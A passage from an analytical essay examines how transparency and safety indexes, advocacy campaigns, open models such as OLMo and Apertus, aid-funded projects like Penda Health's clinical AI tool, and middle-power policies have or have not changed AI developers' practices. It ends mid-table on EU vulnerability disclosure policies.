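Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which people build other products, and the index scores companies on how much they disclose about theirs. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe how the latest edition worked:

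1. The researchers wrote 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses how much computing power it used to train its main model.
2. They collected evidence. Seven companies reported on all 100 indicators themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents.
3. Two researchers scored each indicator separately. They agreed on 89% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion.
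4. Each company saw its provisional score and could reply.
5. The researchers published the scores and the reports, so that anyone could compare the companies.

The right of reply protects companies from mistakes, but it also lets the researchers negotiate, because a company that dislikes its provisional score can improve it by disclosing more before publication. In 2025 companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, and their scores rose by almost 10 points on average.

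An index, unlike a demonstration, does not require the people who run it to follow the practice themselves. A university group that has never trained a frontier model cannot show by example how to disclose the cost of training one, so it can only make other organisations' examples easier to find. In the 2024 edition, at least one developer earned the point on 96 of the 100 indicators, so a company that called a disclosure impossible would usually have to explain how another developer had managed it.

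An index also shows which companies have not followed those examples. Under the earlier decision rule, the examples can make a practice seem less burdensome to a developer, while the ranking makes adopting it matter more to the developer's reputation. The ranking is a form of public pressure, so any change that follows is only partly due to example.

### A charity that ranked aid donors

The best-studied index of this kind covers foreign aid. In 2010 an official at Malawi's finance ministry told the political scientist Catherine Weaver that the ministry did not really know where aid in the country was or what it was doing. Publish What You Fund, a British NGO, tried to change this by ranking donors on what they disclose about their spending. In 2017 it had fewer than ten staff and a budget of about £600,000 (Weaver, *Does the Aid Transparency Index work?*, 2018). By 2020 its Aid Transparency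 Index covered 47 donors and 35 indicators, and Publish What You Fund's *The promise* (2020) describes hundreds of hours of work each year to gather and check the data.

Honig and Weaver (2019), in *A Race to the Top?*, tested whether the index changed donors' behaviour. They built a dataset that tracked the same donors' transparency from 2006 to 2013. They used it to compare donors' performance before and after the NGO began rating them, and to see which donors responded.

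Donors' responses to the index varied widely. In a published correction, Honig and Weaver give the figures behind one of their estimates: −9.0 points for inclusion in the index, and +38.0 for the interaction between inclusion and an agency's independence. If independence runs from 0 to 1, a fully independent agency would gain about 29 points from inclusion, one halfway along the scale would gain about 10, and one with no independence would lose 9. These figures come from one of several statistical models, so they are better evidence that the effect depended on the donor than of its exact size.

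Independence mattered for agencies whose main job is aid, but not for other bodies that give some aid. USAID, the American aid agency, for example, was much more likely to respond to a ranking of aid donors than the Department of Defense was. An aid agency's leaders care more about such a ranking, and they presumably have more freedom to act on it if the agency is independent.

Interviews helped explain why donors responded. Weaver mentions 465 interviews with people involved in aid in seven countries, and the published article draws on more than 150 interviews with key informants between 2010 and 2017. Senior officials worried more about their standing among other donors than about whether a poor score would cost their agency money. Through regular contact with the NGO's staff, they also came to treat its standards as part of doing their job well. A secondary effect was that the index gave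 reformers in national politics, including members of the committees that set aid budgets, clear standards to demand.

These findings fit what DiMaggio and Powell called normative pressure, but there are reasons for caution. Officials may prefer to say they acted out of professional pride rather than fear for their budgets. Weaver also wrote her summary for the NGO's website, though the study appeared in an academic journal. Other efforts were pushing donors toward transparency too, including the International Aid Transparency Initiative's common format for publishing aid data and a pledge by leading donors to make all aid transparent by 2015. A general trend could explain why donors improved, but it explains less well why independent aid agencies responded more than others.

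The panel also ends only a few years after the index began, too early to show whether the improvement lasted. Devex's *Only 25 percent of aid meets transparency benchmark* reports that more than five years after the pledge, only ten donors, responsible for a quarter of all aid, met the index's standard. So the NGO influenced some powerful donors but did not make full transparency the norm.

AI developers have more to lose from disclosure than aid agencies do. An AI company that describes how it trained a model may help its rivals, whereas an aid agency that publishes its project budgets does not give another agency an advantage. Professional standing may therefore be a weaker incentive to disclose when disclosure has a commercial cost.

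### Three years of transparency scores

AI developers' scores rose sharply in the second edition of the transparency index and fell in the third. The table shows the companies with scores in all three editions, along with IBM and xAI (now SpaceXAI).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| xAI | Not scored | Not scored | 14 |
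| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 40.69 |
| Number of companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |

Researchers searched for public information for the first edition of the index, but asked companies to submit reports for the second. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) found that companies newly disclosed information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This added 14.2 points to the average score, about two-thirds of the 21-point rise. The index clearly caused these disclosures in the narrow sense that companies made them in reports for the index or while revising documents in response to it.

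The new disclosures varied in value. AI21 Labs published its first model card, and six companies gave new information about the computing power they had used. But much of the new information about the workers who prepare training data came from companies that said they used no such workers. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate.

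The largest companies improved least. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gained about 7 points on average between 2023 and 2024, compared with 19 for all eight companies that appeared in both editions of the index. AI21 Labs gained 50. If the goal is to change how the dominant developers behave, the overall average overstates the index's success.

There is also little sign that being ranked in 2023 made a company more open in 2024. The six companies that entered the index for the first time in 2024 scored on average only one point less than the eight that had been ranked before. Bommasani and colleagues contrast the index with earlier tests of the gender-classification programs that Buolamwini and Gebru had found to be much less accurate for darker-skinned women. A year later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that the three companies named in the first study had greatly reduced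 the gap, while two companies that had not been tested before still had large ones. Because both groups sold similar products at the same time, that comparison is good evidence that naming companies can lead them to change their products.

The transparency index shows no similar gap, which suggests that asking companies to fill in a detailed report had a larger effect than ranking them the previous year. Ranking may still have had an effect, because the newcomers could read the first edition's indicators and see how other companies had fared.

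The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers changed most of the test. They introduced 55 new indicators, altered 36 and left nine unchanged. Some of the old indicators had been too easy. For example, a company could earn a point by saying that its model was capable of "text generation". It now had to list the abilities it had deliberately trained the model to have. The set of companies also changed, and the researchers had to compile more of the reports themselves. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they could disclose things that no outsider could find.

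Some companies did become less open, regardless of which test is used. OpenAI named Microsoft as its computing provider in 2024 but did not disclose its provider in 2025. Meta stopped disclosing how many chips it used and released Llama 4 without a technical report. Even AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, withheld the energy use and carbon emissions of its training after publishing them the year before.

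According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. One company that declined did not consider itself an AI developer, another thought this kind of transparency unsuitable for a company that sells to businesses, and a third was too busy. Anthropic did not write a report, but its staff discussed the researchers' version with them at length.

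### Why the largest companies stay in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46 in 2025, well below the leaders but above the companies at the bottom. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but see little to gain from a high one. All five belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that it coordinates their answers to the index. The companies could easily have reached similar scores independently, because they have similar businesses and legal worries. xAI, which scored 14, seems to have cared less about avoiding a low rank.

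The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. A bank that builds a service on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about the training data. IBM advertises its openness to such customers, and may have used the index to publicize a quality they already wanted. Its score of 95 still matters as an example because IBM met six indicators that no other company met, including one for naming the sources of its licensed data. But a frontier developer can reply that disclosing the same facts about its own model may be riskier than disclosing them about a small model for businesses.

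Frontier developers are most secretive where disclosure might harm their interests. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each scored on no more than three of the 34 indicators on what goes into a model, such as data and computing power. Details of training data could help copyright owners sue. Google argues that figures on computing power, combined with other information, could help competitors or attackers work out how it builds its models. These objections have some merit, but companies also have an obvious interest in making them.

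Concerns of this kind do not always prevent openness, even about security. An earlier study found that, of 16 companies that had promised the White House they would protect their models' weights, 11 had published nothing about how they did so by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies disclosed their protections in enough detail to earn the point. Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of these disclosures. Anthropic and Google both earned the point, even though they cite security as a reason for withholding other information. A company can describe its general measures against theft without helping a thief much, so the index rewarded a useful disclosure that carried little risk.

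### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, has published an AI Safety Index since 2024. The institute gives a panel of experts evidence on each company, and they assign grades from A to F rather than adding up yes-or-no answers. In the summer 2026 edition, seven experts judged nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. The table gives the overall grades of the five dominant developers.

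| | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | D− | D | D | F |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic first in five of the six areas and OpenAI first in risk assessment. No company scored above D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity. Three companies failed overall: xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral, which came last.

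The experts decide how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. This makes the index harder to exploit, because a company cannot calculate how much one more document would raise its grade. It also makes a bad grade easier to dismiss as opinion. Two panel members, Stuart Russell and David Krueger, have long warned in public that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so a company could object that the judges were unsympathetic.

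Two of the index's 37 indicators are open to a similar objection. One is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, against building superintelligence, and the other is whether it answered the institute's survey. A company may have good reasons to disagree with the statement and still test its models carefully. Even two such indicators make it harder to present the index as a neutral measure of safety.

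Google DeepMind told *The Guardian* in July 2025 that such assessments did not take all of its safety work into account. That is a fair criticism of any index based largely on public information, though Google could weaken it by publishing more. When Reuters asked xAI about the index in December 2025, the company replied "Legacy media lies", in what appeared to be its automatic response to journalists.

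A company may lose points by not answering the survey. In summer 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered it and took the top five places. Their answers may have revealed good practices that the experts would otherwise have missed, or companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to discuss it. The same problem affects the transparency index, where companies that wrote their own reports scored higher.

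There is little evidence that the grades have changed what companies do. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, but the Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. It also says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Anthropic kept its overall grade of C+ and its first place after dropping its promise. Comparison with rivals puts little pressure on the leading company, even if the experts think that none of the companies is doing enough.

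### The campaign to publish whistleblowing policies

Both indexes measure whether companies protect whistleblowers, employees who report wrongdoing or danger. These employees may be the only people who know that a company has skipped a test or ignored a result. A published policy lets employees see whom they can approach, what they can report and how the company has promised to protect them. It also lets outsiders judge whether those promises are adequate.

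OpenAI was the first major AI company to publish a whistleblowing policy, but it did so after a scandal. In July 2024, insiders alleged that its non-disclosure agreements appeared to require staff to seek permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent such reports, and published its policy in October. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes the policy as quite general, with few specific guarantees. The policy also sent complaints through the company's legal team, which would have to defend OpenAI if a complaint became a dispute.

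The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) started a campaign in July 2025 to get more AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Its *AI Companies*, supported by more than 30 organisations and experts, named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral among those that had not. AIWI asked for two levels of transparency. At the first, a company publishes its full policy, including who can use it and how the company investigates reports. At the second, it also publishes regular figures on how many reports it received and what happened to them.

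The first request was specific, easy to meet and similar to what companies in other industries already did, all qualities that Finnemore and Sikkink expected to help a norm spread. AIWI pointed to ASML, which makes the machines used to produce advanced chips, and the Dutch bank ABN Amro. These companies set the example, and AIWI used persuasion and pressure.

Anthropic published its policy in December 2025. Shortly beforehand, Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer that he welcomed the company's decision to be open without a scandal or direct pressure from regulators. This makes the case more informative than OpenAI's, but it does not show that the campaign caused the decision. California had passed SB 53 in September, giving AI workers more protection and requiring more transparency from frontier developers. Anthropic had publicly supported the law, so it may already have been reviewing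 its procedures. The Future of Life Institute had also backed AIWI's campaign while grading companies on the same subject, so the campaign's effect is hard to separate from the index's.

AIWI probably affected the timing and form of the decision more than Anthropic's willingness to protect whistleblowers. A whistleblowing law gives a company reason to improve its internal procedures but does not necessarily prompt it to publish them, which was AIWI's central demand. To be more certain, one would need to know when Anthropic decided to publish and whether its staff used the campaign's arguments internally. OpenAI later revised its policy too, but by then it faced Anthropic's published policy as well as the campaign and the new law, so its revision is even weaker evidence of AIWI's influence.

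Other companies were less receptive. One, which Koch declined to name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI asked the company's employees whether they supported the campaign. The letter suggests that the campaign worried the company, but it responded with a legal threat instead of publishing a policy. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, answered Transformer's questions about publishing one.

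Meta's case also shows that a policy alone is a poor guide to conduct. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook director, cannot promote her critical book about the company because Meta enforced a clause in her contract. An employee deciding whether to report a danger is likely to pay more attention to what happened to Wynn-Williams than to the wording of the policy.

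### Disclosure for the sake of a score

An index that rewards documents gives companies a reason to produce them. This need not be a problem if the documents are useful in themselves. Even if Anthropic describes how it protects its models' weights only to gain a point, customers and officials still learn how it does so. The motive matters more when a company can earn credit without doing the work the indicator is supposed to measure, or can withdraw the information after receiving credit.

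Foreign aid provides an example of the first problem. Oxford Policy Management's *Evaluating aid transparency* found that few people used the aid data that donors published in the common format, and most of those who did were in finance ministries or a few civil society groups. The data did help in some decisions, often after passing through other databases. But donors had become better at publishing data than at informing the people the aid was meant to help, and even those in the top ten of the Aid Transparency Index made no consistent effort to keep people in recipient countries informed.

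Rankings can also encourage outright manipulation. In a 2007 study of American law schools, the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder described how some schools responded to a magazine's league table by hiring their own graduates for temporary jobs. This raised the employment rate that counted towards their rank without improving the graduates' prospects.

AI companies could do something similar with safety tests. An indicator can show whether a developer published a test's results before release, but it is much harder to check whether the test was demanding enough to find a problem. Wan and colleagues try to address this by asking for the code and prompts others would need to repeat a test. In 2025, only IBM met this standard for risk tests. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, which also serve as advertising, but only four reported risk tests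 at the time of release.

It is hard to prove that a company disclosed something only to raise its score. The later withdrawals by OpenAI and AI21 Labs fit that explanation, but both companies had moved on to new models and may have made new decisions about what to disclose. IBM copied the layout of the researchers' sample answers for almost every indicator, which could be a sign of coaching. But IBM could equally have learned from the samples what a useful disclosure looks like, much as aid officials did from regular contact with Publish What You Fund.

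An index's publishers can respond by making the indicators stricter, as the transparency researchers did in 2025, but each change makes it harder to tell whether companies have improved. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from its previous edition and added two, so its grades are easier to compare over time, but companies also have longer to learn what the judges reward. Both organisations could supplement their scores by asking employees, customers and outside testers whether the published practices match what they see. AIWI's second level of transparency would help in the same way, since figures on how a company handled complaints show more about its conduct than its complaints policy does. When Anthropic was preparing to publish its policy in December 2025, OpenAI had not committed to releasing such figures.

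## Open public models and aid-funded systems as working examples

Companies that score badly for transparency often reply that fuller disclosure is impractical. A small actor can answer with a working example. Once a university has trained a useful model on data that anyone can inspect, companies can no longer claim that this is impossible, though they can still argue that it would cost them too much or expose them to lawsuits.

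The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, has released a series of open models called OLMo since February 2024. Swiss public institutions released another open model, Apertus, in September 2025. Aid agencies and their funders try something similar by paying for AI that serves people commercial developers tend to overlook, such as patients at low-cost clinics.

### What a fully open model includes

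Most companies that call a model open publish only its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers it learns in training. People can run and adapt the model but cannot see its training data. *OLMo* (2024) describes a fuller release that includes the exact training data, the code for training and testing, the training logs, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. It acknowledges that the releases of two earlier models, Pythia and BLOOM, had come close to this. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) extended the practice to models with up to 32 billion parameters.

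ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre developed Apertus, whose largest model has 70 billion parameters. They published much the same material with it as OLMo's developers did, except that they supply scripts for rebuilding the training data (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). Outsiders can use these scripts to check whether a test question was in the data, which they can't do with GPT or Claude.

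### How Apertus treats website owners' opt-outs

A website's owner can use a small file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which pages to leave alone. AI developers who respect these files usually apply the rules that were in force when a crawler visited. An owner who objects later is too late, because the old copies stay in the training data. Apertus's developers applied later objections to old copies too:

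1. They ranked websites by how much text each contributed to two large public collections, and took the top million English sites and the top million others.
2. They fetched each site's robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025.
3. Where the file blocked AI crawlers, they removed the blocked pages from all their data back to 2013.

This removed about 8% of their English text and 4% of the rest. They also trained the model with the Goldfish objective, which skips a small share of words to keep the model from learning passages by heart. To test it, they inserted passages from old books into the training data up to 128 times. On average, the model reproduced these no better than passages it had never seen. It did memorise some famous texts, such as parts of the Bible and Shakespeare, which appear online in many slightly different versions.

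Imanol Schlag, who led the technical work, calls Apertus an example of training AI "without stealing other people's intellectual property", according to Swissinfo's *Fact and fiction about the Swiss AI model Apertus*. This overstates what the method can guarantee. The developers treated a site as usable if they could not find its robots.txt file, and they did not check sites outside the top two million. The file also records the wishes of the site's operator, who may not have written its content. Apertus shows that a developer can honour late objections, a more modest achievement than training only on work whose authors agreed.

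### What the models cost and how well they perform

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. The main training run for the largest Apertus model used around 6 million chip-hours, or about $12 million at the same price, though on slightly different chips. Neither figure includes salaries or failed experiments. Electricity alone cost more than a million Swiss francs for Apertus, according to SATW's *Compliant by design*. By comparison, Anthropic was spending $12 million on compute and infrastructure about every three hours in the third quarter of 2026.

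The cost is small for a dominant developer, but few universities could afford it. The Swiss team had access to one of the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, and SATW notes that Switzerland was lucky to buy the chips before the United States restricted their export.

The table gives scores from Hernández-Cano and colleagues' own tests. Meta and Alibaba publish the weights of Llama and Qwen but not the training data.

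| Model | General knowledge | Mathematics and coding | Common sense, several languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 69.6 | 54.4 | 55.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 77.9 | 56.7 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5 | 74.3 | 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.6 | 74.6 | 51.5 |

Apertus did best on the multilingual test, which its developers had prepared it for by drawing about 40% of its training text from languages other than English. It was far behind Llama and Qwen on general knowledge and on mathematics and coding. OLMo 2, whose training data is also public, is less than half the size of Apertus and scored higher on both measures, though Apertus did better on the coding tests alone. Publishing the data therefore cannot be the whole reason for the gap. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that most rival models had received extra training that rewards correct answers in mathematics and code, a method they had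 not yet tried.

An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated that the model was already two years behind the best American models at its launch (Ibrahim, 2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). Version 1.5, released in July 2026, handles images and follows instructions better, but the Zurich agency Liip had still not used it in any work for clients.

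### Who followed the open models

Apertus has influenced other small actors. Ibrahim reports more than four million downloads, at least 70 known deployments and over a hundred adapted versions. The canton of Ticino is adopting it to translate official documents, including sensitive ones from its migration office. AI Singapore used Apertus as the base for a model for Southeast Asian languages because its researchers needed to know exactly what the base model had been trained on. These users wanted openness for its own sake, and most could not have trained such a model themselves.

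There is no documented case of a dominant developer changing its data disclosure or its treatment of opt-outs because of Apertus or OLMo. OpenAI and Google had already told website owners in 2023 how to keep their pages out of AI training, so they did not get the basic idea from Apertus. Several large developers disclosed less about their models in 2025 than in 2024. If one of them does start applying opt-outs to data it has already collected, the EU's AI Act will be a strong alternative explanation, because it requires developers to respect opt-outs. Apertus's developers designed their own rules partly to comply with that law.

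Nvidia is the nearest thing to a large follower. In August 2025 it began publishing much of the training data for its Nemotron models and promised $77 million to support the Allen Institute's open models, alongside $75 million from the American government. But Nvidia earns its money from chips, and every university or company that trains its own model is a potential customer, so it gains from openness in a way that OpenAI and Anthropic do not.

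### DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's change of mind

OpenAI did change its practice after another open release. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasoned through problems about as well as OpenAI's best public model. Eleven days later, a Reddit user asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether his company would release weights too. Altman replied that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that not everyone there agreed and it was not the highest priority (quoted in Willison, 2025). In August OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss, its first open language models since 2019.

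The answer that Willison quotes does not mention DeepSeek. The link to DeepSeek comes from elsewhere, including the headline of Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025), which includes the phrase "DeepSeek shock". But Altman also conceded that DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead. Fortune (2025) explained that this mattered commercially because business customers wanted models they could adapt, and OpenAI found it harder to justify keeping everything closed as its rivals caught up. That August, Altman told CNBC more directly that without an OpenAI release, the world would mostly have built on Chinese open models. He said this was not the only reason for the release, but it "loomed large".

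Competition explains OpenAI's decision to release the weights of gpt-oss better than example does. When DeepSeek released R1, Meta had been releasing weights since 2023 and the Allen Institute had been releasing far more than weights for almost a year, so OpenAI already knew a company could do it. Unlike those earlier releases, R1 was a free alternative good enough to draw customers away. OpenAI also copied only what DeepSeek had done, publishing the weights but not the training data, and it kept its main GPT models closed.

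Example more plausibly explains a smaller change in how much of its models' reasoning OpenAI showed users. DeepSeek's R1 displayed its reasoning in full, while OpenAI showed only a brief summary. In the same Reddit session, Altman promised a more detailed version and credited R1 with changing the company's mind, and OpenAI delivered it within a week. His acknowledgement is good evidence that OpenAI was following DeepSeek, because it was specific, prompt and slightly embarrassing. But DeepSeek was a competitor with a popular product, so it was not a small actor by the definition used here. A university that displayed its model's reasoning might have had no effect.

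### An AI assistant in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship but are not doctors. Penda built a tool called AI Consult that checks their notes during each visit. When an officer finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o along with a summary of Kenyan guidelines. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow one offers advice. A red alert interrupts the officer, who has to acknowledge it but may ignore its recommendation.

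Researchers tested the tool twice in 2025, each time giving it to a randomly chosen half of the officers. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the earlier study, which OpenAI paid for and helped write. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports the later trial, which received funding from the Gates Foundation.

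| | OpenAI-funded study | Gates-funded trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | January to April 2025 | April to July 2025 |
| Size | Nearly 40,000 visits, 106 officers | 9,691 patients, 103 officers |
| Independent review of notes | 108 doctors rated 5,666 visits | Six Kenyan doctors rated 2,000 visits |
| Quality of care | 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan over 70% higher |
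| Patients' health | 3.8% not feeling better with AI, 4.3% without | Treatment failed for 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without |

The tool improved the officers' recorded decisions, but neither study found a significant difference in patients' health. The earlier study compared health outcomes only for the roughly 40% of patients who answered a follow-up call. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) says that treatment failures fell by 23% in the trial, but that figure is the reduction in odds after adjusting for differences between clinics and officers. The unadjusted rate was slightly higher with AI, and chance could explain either result. Treatment rarely fails in primary care, so a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful benefit. But the AI cost only four cents per patient, and reviewers found no serious harm caused by it.

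Penda also learned that a good model was not enough. Officers had to open an earlier version themselves, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Even with automatic alerts, they at first left red warnings unresolved about as often as colleagues who could not see them. The rate fell from 35–40% of visits to 20% after Penda made the tool faster, coached the officers and showed them how they compared with their peers.

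The earlier study got much more attention than most aid projects. According to Devex, *Time* magazine covered it and the aid world saw it as a possible turning point. But it is weak evidence of a small actor's influence on OpenAI, which supplied the money, the model and the panel of doctors. OpenAI's own test also shaped the clinics' study, because OpenAI had recruited those doctors through its work on HealthBench, a test of how models answer health questions that it published two months before the study.

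Penda also did not need OpenAI to change GPT-4o, because it adapted the model through written instructions. In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced another project, Horizon1000, a $50 million plan to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics and surrounding communities by 2028, starting in Rwanda. The plan does not change how OpenAI builds or tests the models that everyone else uses, though it could matter a great deal to patients.

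### African languages and children

Funders have also paid for data that AI developers lack. The Gates Foundation gave $2.2 million to African Next Voices, in which teams in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages. Any developer can use recordings like these to improve its general products, but outsiders may never find out if one does, because the dominant developers keep their training data secret. Unless developers disclose their training data, as the developers of Apertus and OLMo do, the people who made the recordings cannot prove that their work had any effect.

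Developers' tests are easier to observe. OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o included results in five African languages, among them Hausa and Yoruba, from tests it had prepared with outside researchers. This changed how OpenAI assessed a general product, but it came before African Next Voices published its recordings. OpenAI also had a commercial reason for the change, since it wants customers who speak those languages.

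UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children, has issued guidance on AI and children instead of data. It published a draft in 2020, a second version with nine requirements in 2021, and a third in December 2025 that covers chatbots and AI companions. The requirements include protecting children's privacy and putting their development and wellbeing first. Scotland's government adopted the guidance in its AI strategy in 2021, and several organisations tested it, including a hospital in Helsinki that was building a mental health chatbot for teenagers.

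OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, and that December it added principles for users under 18 to the document that sets out how its models should behave. UNICEF's guidance had been available for years by then. The more immediate cause was a lawsuit filed in August 2025 by the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. American regulators then opened an inquiry into AI companions, and California passed a law on them. UNICEF may have helped shape what people expected of such products, but scandal and legal pressure explain the timing far better.

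| Aid-funded work | General products | Tests | Single projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult at Penda | No known change | HealthBench came first | Horizon1000 |
| African-language data | Impossible to tell from outside | OpenAI tested five languages, but before the recordings came out | Developers fund some collections themselves |
| UNICEF's guidance | Parental controls, after a lawsuit | No known change | Pilots, mostly outside the dominant developers |

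### Aid cuts and who pays now

Governments have since withdrawn much of the money that funded work like this. The United States cancelled more than 80% of USAID's programmes in early 2025 and closed the agency that July. Britain is cutting its aid budget from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027, and UNICEF expected its 2026 income to be at least a fifth lower than in 2024.

The cuts probably weaken aid agencies' influence on AI developers, though nobody has measured the effect. An agency that is closing clinics has little money for a trial with thousands of patients or for staff who can question a developer about its results. The remaining money increasingly comes from a few foundations and from the developers. The Gates Foundation paid for the Penda trial and the African recordings, and is OpenAI's partner in Horizon1000. A health ministry that relies on OpenAI for its clinics' software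 may learn a lot about how well the software works, but will find it awkward to publish results that embarrass OpenAI. The cuts also make a tool that costs four cents a visit more attractive, whether or not anyone has shown that it makes patients healthier.

### How a company can dismiss a working example

A dominant developer can accept that Apertus and AI Consult work but deny that they are relevant to its own products. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a professor at the École Polytechnique, told Swissinfo that comparing Apertus with big American companies' models was like comparing a small farmer in Valais with a massive beef producer. The Apertus team encourages the distinction. In EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), Schlag says the project "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". This is a sensible way to protect a public project from unfair comparisons, but it also gives those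 companies a reason to ignore the project.

The users also differ. Trained clinical officers read AI Consult's advice and decided what to do with it, while most people who ask ChatGPT about a symptom have nobody to check the answer. The results may not carry over even to other clinicians. Richard Riley, one of the trial's senior authors, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that researchers still need to test the tool in richer countries, where care is already good.

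Liability may be the hardest difference for a small actor to overcome. The Swiss team chose its data before training began, so publishing the details carried little legal risk. A company that has already trained on copyrighted books would give evidence to people who might sue it if it published the same details. A university's example can't remove that risk, because it comes from the company's past conduct.

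Scale is a weaker excuse for not honouring opt-outs. Checking two million robots.txt files costs a large company no more than it costs a university, so the main question is how much worse a model becomes without the blocked pages. Dongyang Fan and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Apertus, tested this in 2025 by training models with and without those pages. General knowledge hardly suffered, but the models did worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine when the data left out major publishers. These models had only 1.5 billion parameters, so a frontier developer can still doubt that the result holds for larger ones. Repeating the comparison at the size of Apertus would mean paying for the training run twice.

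## What middle powers can do by example and by convening

Universities and public laboratories can build a working example, but it takes a government to write national policy, open treaty talks or summon the heads of AI companies to a summit. A middle power is a state with real diplomatic and technical capacity but no leading AI industry. The Netherlands and Canada, both middle powers, helped to spread norms in computer security and warfare long before frontier AI became a concern. Britain, South Korea and Singapore have since tried to influence AI developers, mostly by bringing them together.

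### The Dutch disclosure guideline

The Dutch government was among the first to make coordinated vulnerability disclosure national policy. Its National Cyber Security Centre published a guideline in 2013 and later added advice on how organisations and researchers should communicate. The guideline helps organisations set their own rules for reporting flaws, the time allowed for repairs and any reward for the reporter. The centre says in *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* that it has handled hundreds of reports since 2013.

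The government follows the practice itself. Researchers who find a flaw in a central government system can report it under a pseudonym. The centre replies within three days and credits them if they wish. The centre also steps in when a system's owner ignores a report.

Dutch companies then took up coordinated vulnerability disclosure. In April 2016 Rabobank and CIO-Platform Nederland, an association of IT managers, launched the *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Manifesto*, whose signatories promised to fix flaws in good time and recommend the practice to their peers. The Dutch government promoted the practice abroad through the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, a network in which governments and companies share methods. *Software Vulnerabilities Disclosure* (Pupillo, 2017) described the Dutch as Europe's leaders, with France's cybersecurity agency also active and Italy catching up.

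The table shows how far national policies had spread among the EU's 27 members. The 2021 figures come from *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policies in the EU* (2022), a study by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The 2026 figures come from a count of the entries in ENISA's online map, *CVD Policy*.

| | In place | On the way | Nothing started or listed |
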